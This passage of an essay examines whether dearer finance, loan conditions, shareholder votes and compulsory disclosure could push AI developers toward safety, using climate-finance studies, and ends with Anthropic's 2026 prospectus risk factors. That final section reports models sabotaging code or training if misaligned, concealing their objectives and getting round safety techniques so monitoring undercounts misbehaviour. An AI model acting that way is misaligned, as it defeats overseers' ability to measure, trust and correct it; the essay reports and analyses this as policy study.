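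The score would have to measure something a developer can't easily fake. Carbone and colleagues' result on climate promises suggests that an agency might reward a developer for publishing a safety policy, even if the policy changed nothing. Tests by outsiders with access to unreleased models would be better evidence, but developers would have to grant that access. To avoid the conflict of interest that credit rating agencies had in 2008, developers should not choose their own testers. A levy on all developers could pay for the tests, and a public body could assign the testers.

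Regulators can't order credit rating agencies to use the results of AI safety tests. American law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them, and European law has a similar ban, so that governments can't press agencies to give favoured borrowers better ratings. A legislature could instead give agencies a financial reason to use the results. If a developer that failed an independent safety test lost its licence to sell a model, the result would affect its revenue, and an agency would have to consider it when judging whether the developer would repay its lenders.

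## Whether dearer finance changes what companies do

A bank surcharge or a credit downgrade makes financing more expensive for a developer. The argument's fifth premise is that the developer then acts more safely. Nobody has tested this on AI companies, but investors and banks have spent years trying to change how polluters behave by selling shares in them or refusing them loans, and economists have studied the results.

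Three things have to happen for this to work. A financier must sell, refuse to lend or charge more. The company's overall cost of capital must then rise. Finally, the company must respond by behaving better, not just by shrinking or cutting something else.

The second step often fails because other lenders replace the ones that leave, as in Brazil, where smaller banks took over the lending that large banks gave up. A company that borrows $100 million from each of ten banks at 5 percent pays $50 million a year in interest. If one bank leaves, the company can ask each of the other nine for about $11 million more. If they agree at the same rate, the company still pays $50 million, and the bank that left can truthfully report that it no longer finances the company. If nine banks leave, the last one will probably not want to lend $1 billion to a single customer, so the company has to pay more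 or shrink.

### Why selling shares has so little effect

When an investor sells shares in an oil company, the company neither gains nor loses cash. The buyer probably cares less about the climate than the seller did. The sale can hurt the company only by lowering its share price, which would reduce the money it raises from any new shares it issues.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, derive a formula for how much this raises the company's cost of capital. The increase depends on the fraction of investors' money that avoids "dirty" companies, the fraction of companies that are dirty, and, most of all, how closely the returns on dirty and clean shares move together. If oil shares and other shares nearly always rise and fall together, an ordinary investor can hold a little more oil and a little less of everything else without much extra risk, and will do so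 for a tiny discount.

In the United States, socially conscious investors hold less than 2 percent of stock market wealth, about a quarter of companies count as dirty, and clean and dirty shares move together very closely. With these inputs, avoiding the dirty companies raises their cost of capital by 0.0044 percentage points. A company that sold $1 billion of new shares would have to earn its shareholders an extra $44,000 a year. Over 80 percent of the market would have to join in for the effect to matter. Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at companies that entered or left the index tracked by the largest social index fund, and found little effect on their share prices.

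The figure for AI developers would be different, because there are fewer of them and their shares may not move as closely with the rest of the market. As a rough guide, though, 0.0044 percentage points on the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share sale is about $3.6 million a year. That amount would have to be about 200 times larger to reach 1 percent of the $70 billion Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure over 12 months.

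### When expensive money makes a company worse

Even a large rise in the cost of capital could backfire. Hartzmark and Shue (2023), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, measured how much a company's environmental impact changes when its cost of capital changes, which they call impact elasticity. Dirty companies became much dirtier when their cost of capital rose, while clean companies improved slightly at best when theirs fell.

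This makes sense for a company that is short of money. A steelmaker can keep running its old furnace, which brings in cash this year, or build a cleaner one, which costs a lot now and may take ten years to pay for itself. More expensive financing makes keeping the old furnace more attractive.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Hartzmark and Shue also blame investors for focusing on percentage reductions in emissions, which rewards trivial cuts by companies that were already clean. A safety score for AI could have the same flaw. For example, a small medical AI company might halve its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.0005 percent, while a frontier developer cuts its own from 1 to 0.9 percent. The small company would have the larger percentage reduction, but the frontier developer would have removed 200 times as much risk.

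### Selling shares compared with voting them

An investor who keeps their shares can vote for the company to change. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting in a mathematical model. In the model, voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about harm to others, whereas selling does so only if all investors care a lot.

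To see why, suppose a company with a million equal shareholders could spend $10 million to spare its neighbours $50 million of harm. A shareholder with the deciding vote would give up only $10 to prevent all of that harm, and anyone who cares a little about others would easily choose to do so. If the same person sold the shares instead, somebody else would buy them and the neighbours would be no better off.

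If most investors are purely selfish, however, they would vote the spending down. Selling is then more effective than voting, though neither generally produces the best outcome.

### Banks that made climate promises

Banks might have more influence than shareholders. A bank that has lent to a company for years knows a lot about it, and a new bank would have to learn all of this before lending on the same terms.

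*Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2024) studied 2,216 companies worldwide between 2013 and 2018. It used the climate promises of 27 banks that joined the Science Based Targets initiative, whose members agree to set emission targets in line with climate science. It compared companies that had borrowed from these banks before 2013 with companies that hadn't, and checked whether the difference was larger for heavy emitters.

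Debt at heavy emitters fell modestly after the 27 banks made their promises. Among companies with ties to those banks, one that emitted about 14 times as much carbon as another ended up with 5.5 percent less debt, relative to similar companies without such ties. The banks mostly dropped out of loans and changed prices only a little. Heavy emitters didn't replace the lost loans with bonds or new shares. Their total assets fell by about 2 percent and their investment by about 4 percent.

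The first two steps worked, but the third did not. The heavy emitters that lost credit did not cut their emissions any more than other companies over the next three years, and they were no more likely to set climate targets. They became more profitable, perhaps because they dropped projects with low or slow returns. Their environmental ratings also improved, mainly on a component that measures awareness of green business opportunities. Kacperczyk and Peydró consider this a sign of greenwashing. The banks seem to have been sceptical too, since they cut credit most sharply to heavy emitters that had announced their own climate targets.

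Three years may be too short to see a company replace its factories. The fall in debt is also less certain when the study compares only companies in the same narrow industry and year, because the effect shrinks by more than a third and is no longer statistically significant.

A later and much larger wave of promises seems to have failed at the first step. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) examines the now-disbanded Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which 34 of the 331 banking groups in the paper's European data had joined. Those 34 included most of the largest banks and accounted for over 60 percent of European bank lending, so polluters would have noticed if all of them had stopped lending to them.

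After joining, the banks lent as much to the industries they had promised to clean up as other banks did, and at similar interest rates. The study can rule out a cut in this lending of more than 2.6 percent. Nor did the banks increase their lending to renewable power projects any faster than other banks. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets, and the borrowers' officially verified emissions did not fall significantly. The banks themselves benefited, since their environmental, social and governance ratings rose by more than half a notch on average.

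Kacperczyk and Peydró suggest that the earlier promises were more serious because few banks were making them, and that joining meant less once everybody did. The two studies also use different data. Kacperczyk and Peydró's data cover only syndicated loans, which Sastry and colleagues put at less than 15 percent of the banks' portfolios, while the European records include nearly every company that owes a bank more than €25,000.

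### Banks that stopped financing coal

The best evidence that withdrawing finance can work comes from coal. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, collected the policies of 82 banks that had promised to limit coal financing. These banks had been providing about 60 percent of the industry's debt.

Some of the policies were much stricter than others. The Japanese bank MUFG ruled out little more than new coal power plants and mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays also stopped financing companies that earned more than half their revenue from coal, and planned to lower that limit to 30 percent in 2025 and 10 percent in 2030. Green and Vallee scored each policy by the share of typical coal deals that it would eventually forbid. MUFG scored 0.14 and Barclays scored 0.93.

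Green and Vallee then measured each coal company's exposure by whether the banks that had lent to it before had adopted strict policies. A company with one standard deviation more exposure raised 20 percent less debt a year. They found no sign that it borrowed more from new banks or sold more shares instead. After 2015, a power plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41 percent more likely to close in a given year. Before 2015, when few banks had such policies, plants with more exposed owners were no more likely to close.

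The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies had prevented 0.62 gigatons of emissions by 2021, about as much as 12 million petrol cars emit over their lifetimes. The 2024 draft had estimated one gigaton.

Green and Vallee find that when the same company borrowed in the same year, it got less from banks with strict policies than from banks with weak ones. That would be odd if the company simply wanted less money, so it is a good answer to the objection that coal was already in trouble and banks adopted strict policies because their coal customers were doing badly. A more serious problem is that borrowing fell mostly at mining companies, while the closures were at power plants. Green and Vallee think that power companies kept borrowing to move into other kinds of energy. This is plausible, but it means that the study doesn't clearly show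 all three steps happening at the same companies.

Other campaigns had much less effect. Green and Vallee cite a study of American banks that promised to stop financing mountaintop mines but apparently didn't keep the promise. They also cite research on Operation Choke Point, in which the US Department of Justice pressed banks to drop certain controversial businesses. Only a small number of banks were involved, and the businesses replaced all the lost credit with loans from other lenders.

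### How frontier AI compares with coal

Green and Vallee argue that withdrawing finance is most likely to work when an industry needs a lot of outside money, gets it through banks and can't easily get it elsewhere. They also think a bank's policy has to be precise enough for outsiders to check.

| Condition | Coal | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Needs large investments | Yes, in plants that run for decades | Yes, in data centres and chips that age quickly |
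| Depends on banks | Heavily, for loans and for help selling bonds | Much less, because developers have shareholders, suppliers and sometimes other profitable businesses |
| Has few replacement lenders | Yes, once many large banks had adopted policies | No |
| Is easy for a bank to identify | Yes, by the share of revenue from coal | No, because nobody has an agreed measure of a dangerous developer |

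Frontier AI clearly meets only the first condition. A stock market listing may make developers even harder to influence. In *Banking on Carbon*, Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala (2024) studied lending to companies affected by cap-and-trade rules, under which a government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Heavy emitters got shorter loans at higher interest rates, and more nonbank lenders lent to them. But these changes were mostly at private companies, and the credit terms of listed companies hardly changed.

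Companies that build data centres with borrowed money are more like the coal industry. If most large banks refused to lend to them, construction would probably slow. But the slowdown would affect careful and careless developers alike, unless the banks could tell whose models would run in each data centre.

The banks also had a simpler aim with coal. They wanted less of it, which doesn't require companies to improve, because an owner who can't raise money to repair a plant may close it. Most people who want safer AI developers don't want all of them to close, but want them to do something difficult, such as testing models thoroughly or protecting them from theft. Kacperczyk and Peydró's study is closer to this case. The heavy emitters mostly stayed in business and could have become cleaner, but they got smaller instead.

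Dearer finance might still help safer developers grow at the expense of careless ones. Some evidence in the same study supports this. After the banks' promises, companies in the cleanest fifth increased their investment by 17 percent relative to companies in the dirtiest fifth. But moving money between developers would reduce catastrophic risk less than it would change sales or market share, because a careless developer that shrank by a tenth could still release one very dangerous model.

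### What a developer would cut

A developer that has to pay more for finance could build fewer data centres, spend less on safety, or try to earn revenue sooner. It spends most of its money on computing, so it would probably cut some of that spending. People who think AI is advancing too fast to control would welcome that cut even if the developer became no more careful.

The other two responses would make things worse. Safety research brings in little revenue in the short term, and customers may not notice if a developer does less of it. A higher cost of capital also makes waiting more expensive. If extra testing delays $10 billion of revenue by six months, the delay costs the developer about $500 million at a 10 percent cost of capital and $600 million at 12 percent. A two-point increase meant to punish recklessness would therefore add about $100 million to the cost of the extra testing.

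A company with plenty of cash can also afford to hold back a model it is worried about, while one that will soon run out of money may feel it has to release it. Hartzmark and Shue found a similar pattern among polluting companies, but nobody has shown that AI developers respond the same way.

The incentive is much better if being careful lowers the developer's financing costs. Suppose investors charge 12 percent but accept 10 percent from a developer that passes the six months of testing. On $50 billion of capital, passing would save $1 billion a year, more than the $500 million the delay costs. However, this works only if investors trust the test and enough of them would charge the higher rate to any developer that failed it.

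### Safety conditions in loans

A lender can also set conditions in the loan contract instead of charging more. LSE, a university in London, describes how banks can use such conditions to encourage clients to cut emissions, although its 2025 review found that banks' overall progress on climate was weak. In a sustainability-linked loan, for example, the interest rate falls if the borrower meets an environmental target and rises if it doesn't, often by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. An adjustment of 0.05 points on all of Anthropic's $6.2 billion of debt would be worth $3.1 million a year, which is too little to influence many decisions.

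A condition on the loan could give a developer a much stronger reason to improve security than a higher interest rate would. Banks might agree to lend $10 billion for a data centre in five stages of $2 billion, and release each stage only after outside experts had confirmed that the developer's models were well protected against theft. A developer that failed the third inspection would have a half-built data centre and no money to finish it. An extra half point of interest, by comparison, would cost at most $50 million a year.

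The banks might well forgive the failure and release the money, because a half-built data centre is poor security for the $4 billion they had already lent. To make the threat believable, the contract could require an independent party to approve any exception. A developer with other sources of money could refuse the condition from the start, so it would work best on developers that badly needed the loan.

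Berk and van Binsbergen suggest that responsible investors fund unprofitable projects with large benefits for society, which is almost the reverse of withdrawing finance. These projects may go ahead only if a responsible investor pays, whereas somebody else will fund a profitable project if that investor refuses. For AI, this could mean an interest-free loan that a developer may spend only on security or outside testing. The investor would lose money on the loan but would know what it had paid for.

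No lender appears to have announced a loan in 2025 or 2026 that depends on a frontier developer passing safety tests. Lenders do attach other conditions, such as the rating terms in Anthropic's credit line.

### Shareholder votes on safety

Large pension funds have a selfish reason to vote for caution, because they own shares in nearly every company that a catastrophe would damage. In the earlier example, releasing a model three months early made the developer's owners $5 billion better off, although it raised the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point.

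Suppose a fund owns 0.1 percent of the developer and of every other listed company, and $3 trillion of the damage would fall on those other companies. The early release would make the fund $5 million on its shares in the developer but cost it an average of $30 million on its other shares. The fund would be $25 million worse off on average, so it should vote against the release, while a founder whose whole fortune is in the developer would vote for it.

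Founders often have more votes than other shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board. American shareholder proposals are also usually advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes.

No frontier developer appears to have held a shareholder vote in 2025 or 2026 on whether to delay a model or submit it to outside tests for catastrophic risk. Shareholders have voted on some narrower questions about AI. In June 2025, for example, Alphabet's shareholders rejected a request for a human rights assessment of the company's AI-driven advertising.

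## Whether compulsory climate disclosure cut emissions

A disclosure rule can change what a company does even if no lender charges it more and no shareholder sells. Its effects are also easier to study than those of most financial rules, because several governments have made some companies publish their emissions while similar companies across a border, or just below a size limit, did not have to.

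### How publishing a number can change a company

If a law makes a cement company publish its yearly emissions for the first time, investors may sell its shares, or keep them and press the board to cut emissions. These responses are the only way disclosure can affect emissions through finance, and selling shares seems to have very little effect on a company's cost of capital.

Customers and campaigners may react too. A builder that has promised to use low-carbon materials can now see which supplier to drop, and a newspaper can list the worst polluters.

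The company may also discover wasted fuel while producing the figure. Somebody has to collect the fuel bills from every kiln, and may notice that one burns 15 percent more coal per tonne of cement than the others. Repairing that kiln saves money, so the company might do it even if nobody outside read the report.

Finally, managers can compare their company with its rivals. If a competitor makes the same cement with 20 percent less carbon, the managers know it can be done, and they may not want to rank last again the next year.

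### Britain's emissions rule of 2013

For financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013, British companies listed on a main stock exchange had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in the annual report. They had to include emissions from the fuel they burned, the facilities they ran, and the generation of the electricity and heat they bought. They also had to give an emissions ratio, such as tonnes per pound of sales. The rule left out emissions by suppliers and customers, which are the largest part for most companies.

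Many of these companies had already published emissions information, but not in a comparable form. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, give the example of Unilever and Tesco. In 2012, one reported its total reduction since 2008 and the other its percentage change from year to year, so an investor couldn't tell which emitted more. A year later, both reported their emissions in tonnes.

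*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful study of the British rule. It compared 24 British companies with 104 from other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. The data came from the EU's carbon trading system, which requires large industrial sites to hold a permit for every tonne they emit and to have their emissions independently verified. Emissions were therefore measured the same way before and after the rule. Direct emissions at the British companies fell by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their profit margins.

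This is a little surprising because the EU already published emissions for each site, so anyone willing to add them up could find a company's total. The rule only put that total where people would see it.

The main weakness is the small number of British companies in the sample, most of them manufacturers. The estimate has also changed a lot since a 2020 draft, in which Downar and colleagues put the fall in emissions at 14 to 18 percent, so the result seems sensitive to choices of method.

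Jouvenot and Krueger studied a larger group, comparing 163 British companies with 356 from the rest of Europe between 2009 and 2016. Using emissions that the companies reported themselves, they found that the British companies' total emissions fell by about 15 percent relative to the others. Emissions from purchased electricity fell by 19 percent, and direct emissions by only about 8 percent.

The electricity result is hard to attribute to the disclosure rule, because a company's reported emissions also depend on how its grid generates power. Suppose a supermarket chain buys 100 million kilowatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. It reports 50,000 tonnes. If power stations then switch from coal to gas and the grid emits only 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the chain reports 35,000 tonnes, a fall of 30 percent, even though it uses the same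 amount of electricity.

Britain began taxing carbon from power stations in 2013, the same year as the disclosure rule, which makes the effects of the two policies hard to separate. According to Leroutier (2021), the tax rose from €5.90 a tonne to €26 by 2017. Coal's share of British electricity fell from 40 percent in 2012 to 7 percent in 2017. The journal version, *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization*, compares Britain with a weighted mix of other European countries and estimates that the tax lowered power-station emissions by an average of 20 to 26 percent a year. Downar and colleagues left power stations out of their sample to avoid confusing the tax's effect with that of disclosure.

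The 8 percent figure is therefore more believable, especially since two studies with different data both found it for direct emissions. The reduction was probably a one-off. *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* (Witney, 2026) reviews the British studies and concludes that the cuts lasted but were likely the easy ones, which companies can't repeat every year. One of the reviewed studies, by Tang and Demeritt, found only limited evidence of substantial cuts. Emissions at about three-quarters of its 139 companies either rose steadily or fell steadily from 2012 to 2015, which suggests that the rule made little difference to their direction.

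### The American reporting programme

Since 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency has required industrial sites to report their emissions if they emit more than a set amount, usually 25,000 tonnes a year. The programme initially covered more than 6,200 sites, which together produced about half of the country's emissions. The sites began measuring in 2010, but the agency did not publish any figures until January 2012, so researchers can separate the effect of measuring from the effect of publishing.

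*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American sites with Canadian ones, which had been publishing their emissions since 2004. After the American sites began publishing theirs, their emissions fell by 7.9 percent relative to those of the Canadian sites. The companies also increased their investment, which suggests that they paid for improvements and didn't just produce less.

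Measuring alone had no significant effect. This result is less certain than the 7.9 percent, because nobody had measured most of these sites' emissions before 2010, and Tomar had to estimate them for 2008 and 2009. The main result is also limited, because only two years of measured American data exist from before publication, which is a short period for checking that emissions in the two countries were following the same trend.

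*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) used data from 2004 to 2018 to compare American power stations that had to report their emissions with smaller ones that didn't. At the reporting plants, emissions per unit of electricity fell by 7 percent relative to the exempt ones. But many companies owned both kinds of plant, and at their exempt plants, emissions per unit rose by 25 to 56 percent relative to plants whose owners had nothing to report. Yang and colleagues found no fall for companies as a whole, and they think owners were moving pollution to where the public wouldn't see it. The abstract of the later journal version repeats this conclusion.

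The shift is worrying, but it probably doesn't explain why company-level emissions showed no fall, because exempt plants are small by definition. Suppose a company has one reporting plant that emits 1 million tonnes and one exempt plant that emits 20,000. A 7 percent cut at the first saves 70,000 tonnes, and a 50 percent rise at the second adds back only 10,000. More likely, the company-level comparison is too imprecise to detect a modest change. Companies with at least one reporting plant make up 93 percent of the observations, which leaves very few to compare them with.

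Natural gas also became cheap during these years, which complicates Yang and colleagues' findings. Plants that had to report were more likely to switch fuel, and the difference was large among those that burned coal or oil. The researchers reasonably ask why cheap gas would lead a coal plant just above the reporting limit to switch more readily than a similar plant just below it. But most reporting plants are far above the limit, and a big coal plant may have had more to gain from cheap gas.

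Other work on American rules is less favourable. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied the same federal programme and found that the companies it covered improved their carbon intensity significantly more than other companies did, but did not cut their total emissions any more than the others. A company that emits 10 percent less per dollar of sales but sells 11 percent more has improved its intensity, yet it emits about as much as before. Daniel Matisoff's 2013 study of earlier state-level programmes found no effect on power stations' emissions.

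### France's rule for investors

A French law that took effect in January 2016 required investors in shares and bonds (insurers, pension funds and asset managers) to publish the carbon footprint of their portfolios, their exposure to climate risks and their plans for dealing with those risks (Marten and Rowley, 2024, *Carbon Disclosures on Investors*). The law exempted banks.

In *Showing off cleaner hands*, Mésonnier and Nguyen (2021) compared the French investors' holdings with those of French banks and of financial institutions elsewhere in the euro area. After the law took effect, the investors cut their investments in fossil fuel companies by about 40 percent relative to the comparison group.

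This is the largest reduction in any of these studies, but it is a reduction in holdings, not emissions. If an insurer sells an oil company's bonds to a bank, the insurer's report looks cleaner but the oil company loses no money. The same is true of shares. The French rule, like the British one, clearly changed the behaviour of those who had to report, but French investors could improve their figures by selling assets, while British companies could burn less fuel.

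Passing a disclosure law doesn't guarantee that companies will even file reports. Another French law requires companies with more than 500 employees to file carbon reports. Bourveau, Garel and Romec (2024) found in *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* that only half of them filed even one between 2014 and 2021. In Britain, about 98 percent of the companies covered were reporting by the end of 2016. British companies must put their emissions figures in an annual report that the board approves and an auditor reviews, and directors can face fines for failing to comply.

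| Study | Who was compared | Period | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues | 24 British and 104 other EU companies | 2009–2018 | Direct emissions down 8% | Few British companies |
| Jouvenot and Krueger | 163 British and 356 other European companies | 2009–2016 | Total emissions down 15% | Includes the effect of a cleaner grid |
| Tomar | American and Canadian industrial sites | Before and after 2012 | Emissions down 7.9% | Two measured years before publication |
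| Yang and colleagues | Reporting and exempt American power stations | 2004–2018 | Emissions per unit of electricity down 7% | Cheap gas; no fall found for whole companies |
| Bauckloh and colleagues | American companies inside and outside the federal programme | Before and after 2010 | Intensity improved, total emissions did not | Doesn't show which sites improved |
| Mésonnier and Nguyen | French investors, and banks and foreign institutions | Before and after 2016 | Fossil fuel holdings down about 40% | Measures holdings, not emissions |

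### Sales, offshoring and carbon prices

A company can report lower emissions without reducing total emissions, most simply by selling a dirty factory. If a company that emits 1 million tonnes sells a plant that emits 200,000, its next report shows a 20 percent fall, but the plant keeps emitting under its new owner. Downar and colleagues guarded against this by excluding every site that changed owners, and they also excluded sites that closed. Jouvenot and Krueger used company totals and adjusted for the size of a company's assets, but that adjustment would not fully remove the effect of selling an unusually dirty plant.

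Moving production abroad is harder to rule out. The EU's records cover only European sites, so a British company that shifted work from Wales to India would appear to have cut its emissions. Downar and colleagues acknowledge this, though they cite other research that found no such shifting between countries. Companies can also move emissions without moving abroad, for instance by closing a factory's generator and buying electricity instead.

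If companies were simply moving polluting work to suppliers, the suppliers' emissions should rise. *Mandatory GHG disclosure and corporate emissions*, a cross-country study by Tan, Luo and Su on the programme of a 2026 conference, finds that these indirect emissions also fell after disclosure became compulsory. Tan, Luo and Su take this as a sign of real improvement. Jouvenot and Krueger found no change in supplier emissions among British companies. Neither result suggests large-scale shifting, but companies estimate much of what their suppliers emit, so these figures are far less reliable than those for their own factories.

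The EU's carbon trading system also complicates the British result, because it limits total emissions and every site in Downar and colleagues' data needed permits under it. A factory that emits 10,000 tonnes less can sell 10,000 permits to another factory, which may then emit 10,000 tonnes more. The 8 percent fall at the British sites may therefore have reduced Europe's total emissions by much less than those sites cut. The EU has withdrawn some surplus permits since 2019, which weakens this effect. The finding is still evidence that disclosure changes conduct, because the British companies made cuts that the others did not.

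### Why companies responded

Investors paid attention to the British figures. From the day before a company's first report to the day after, shares in high emitters did about 2.5 percentage points worse than shares in low emitters. Jouvenot and Krueger also found that large investors' ownership of high emitters fell by about 4 percentage points relative to low emitters. In the American power industry, reporting plants that belonged to S&P 500 companies made larger cuts than other reporting plants.

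It isn't clear that investors caused the cuts. Witney finds no strong direct evidence that they did, and cites research showing that companies don't closely follow small changes in their cost of capital. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from capital markets, customers or the general public after the American figures came out. High emitters in Britain got more bad press about their emissions after the rule, so public pressure may have mattered more there.

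There is better evidence that managers cut emissions because they compared their sites with rivals'. In Tomar's data, the spread of emissions within an industry narrowed by 20 to 31 percent after publication, as one would expect if the worst performers were catching up. Sites that were dirtier than their peers also made larger cuts afterwards. Most convincingly, this pattern appeared only when Tomar ranked the sites using figures that were already public at the time. Newer figures, which managers could not yet have seen, did not predict the cuts, which is hard to explain unless managers were reading one another's reports.

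Companies also seem to have cut emissions partly because they feared government action. Tomar found larger cuts at sites in states whose senators favoured action on climate change. A company that expects a carbon tax has good reason to compare its emissions with its competitors', because dirtier companies will pay more. Carbone and colleagues' work on credit ratings is broadly consistent with this.

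The British and American evidence differs on whether measuring emissions showed managers something they had ignored. Tang and Demeritt's interviews suggest that many British companies in energy-intensive industries cut emissions because they saw a way to save money, and some had never measured their emissions until the law made them. The American sites did not respond to measurement until the figures became public. Perhaps managers who already track their fuel spending learn little more from measuring emissions.

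### Prose about risk

A legal survey of this research, *Does Climate Disclosure Work to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, has the phrase "cautious optimism" in its subtitle. Such optimism seems fair for rules that require companies to publish their emissions in tonnes. But the usual model for AI disclosure is the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), and three of their four headings call mostly for written description. The fourth, metrics and targets, includes emissions, so a company that followed the recommendations fully would publish tonnes as well. While the recommendations were voluntary, however, a company could follow the easy parts and skip the rest.

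Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke examined what companies did with that freedom. There were thousands of annual reports, too many to read by hand, so they trained ClimateBERT, a language model that classifies passages but doesn't write new ones. They trained it first on climate-related text to cover the vocabulary, and then on examples that people had already labelled, so that it could apply the same labels to new reports.

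*Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, a 2022 paper, used the model to study companies that publicly supported the TCFD. It concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk, meaning statements that are easy to make and don't bind the company. The companies tended to report on the less useful parts of the TCFD's recommendations and say little about strategy, metrics and targets.

A second paper, in 2024, covered 14,584 annual reports from large listed companies between 2010 and 2020. This time the model identified climate commitments and classified each as specific or vague. "We will cut emissions from our kilns by 30 percent by 2030" is specific, while "we are committed to a sustainable future" is vague. A report's cheap talk score is the percentage of its commitments that are vague, so a report with 30 vague commitments out of 40 scores 75 percent.

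Companies in voluntary disclosure schemes scored higher for empty talk on climate than other companies, while those that investors had singled out for direct pressure on climate scored lower. Higher scores were also associated with faster growth in emissions and more negative press coverage.

These are correlations, and a company with rising emissions may have more reason to be vague. The model also classifies wording without checking whether it is true, so a precise promise that the company has no intention of keeping would count in its favour. The papers also don't show what happens when a government makes TCFD reports compulsory. Bingler and her co-authors thought making them compulsory was the remedy. Witney is more cautious and says it is unclear whether Britain's newer rules, which follow the TCFD, will have the same effect as the 2013 rule.

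There is good reason to doubt that compulsory climate disclosure cuts emissions when companies don't have to report figures. Comparison between rivals, the mechanism with the best evidence behind it, hardly works without them. Suppose one company writes, "The board reviews climate-related risks annually and considers them to be of moderate severity in the medium term," and its rival writes something very similar. Nobody can tell which is doing better, and both can print the same sentence every year for a decade. If one instead reports 812,000 tonnes of emissions and the other 640,000, their managers know which company is behind, and next year's figures will show whether anything has changed.

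Writing a narrative report may still force a board to discuss a subject it might otherwise avoid. Some British evidence suggests that senior managers paid more attention to climate after 2013, but their companies also had a figure to discuss. Christophers fears that reliance on disclosure could even cause the sudden collapse in asset prices that regulators want to prevent. That would be more likely if vague reports convinced investors that somebody had the risk under control.

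Companies that must publish numbers improve what those numbers cover and may neglect or worsen the rest. British companies cut the emissions that the law named but not those of their suppliers, and American utilities apparently let their exempt plants get dirtier. A number for catastrophic AI risk would probably be easier to manipulate than an emissions figure, which an official can check against the fuel a factory bought. If AI developers had to publish how many times their models had behaved dangerously in tests, a developer could halve its figure by running half as many tests.

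## What AI developers tell investors about catastrophe

When Anthropic offered shares to the public in October 2026, it had to disclose the risks to investors, and it listed harm to all of humanity among them. Most of the warning is prose, like the voluntary climate reports that researchers dismissed as empty talk. But the warning has stronger legal backing, because American law makes a company compensate investors it misleads when selling them shares.

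### What a prospectus must contain

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its owners and managers, its plans for the money and any important lawsuits, and includes audited accounts. SEC staff check that the document is complete and clear, but they don't assess whether the shares are a good investment. They comment on drafts, and the company files amended versions in response. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially and made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026.

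The prospectus must also list risk factors, the important facts that make an investment speculative or risky. SEC rules call for a concise section, discourage warnings that would fit any business, and require a summary if the section is longer than 15 pages. Anthropic's section took up 93 of 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250.

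Risk factors also protect companies against lawsuits. Ervine (2026) gives this as one of their two purposes in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, a post on a securities law blog. An investor who loses money because of a danger described in the prospectus will struggle to argue that the company hid it.

The main threat comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact, or omits one that is required or needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't.

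If Anthropic had concealed the theft of a model, and its shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $50 when the news came out, investors who bought in the offering could claim up to $33 a share. The offering covered 1.127 billion shares, so claims could reach about $37 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. If the shares became worthless, claims could reach $93.5 billion.

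That is a serious threat even to a company of Anthropic's size, but this law compensates only investors. If the thieves used the model to kill a million people, the victims' families could not claim anything under it.

A company with this liability has good reason to warn about everything it can think of, which makes its risk factor section long. It also has to be careful not to describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet over quarterly reports that referred back to general warnings about security, even though the company had already found a flaw that exposed users' data. Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle.

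### What Anthropic wrote

In its SEC filing, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The sentence gives no probability and doesn't make clear whether the company shares these concerns.

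*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If a model doing this work were misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developer did not intend, it could introduce flaws into the company's systems or the training of later models.

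Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This is probably the most important admission in the filing. Suppose that models misbehave in 100 of every million tasks and the developer's monitoring catches 90 of those cases. If the models get better at hiding misbehaviour and the monitoring catches only 50, the developer will report a fall of almost half even though the models misbehave as often as before.

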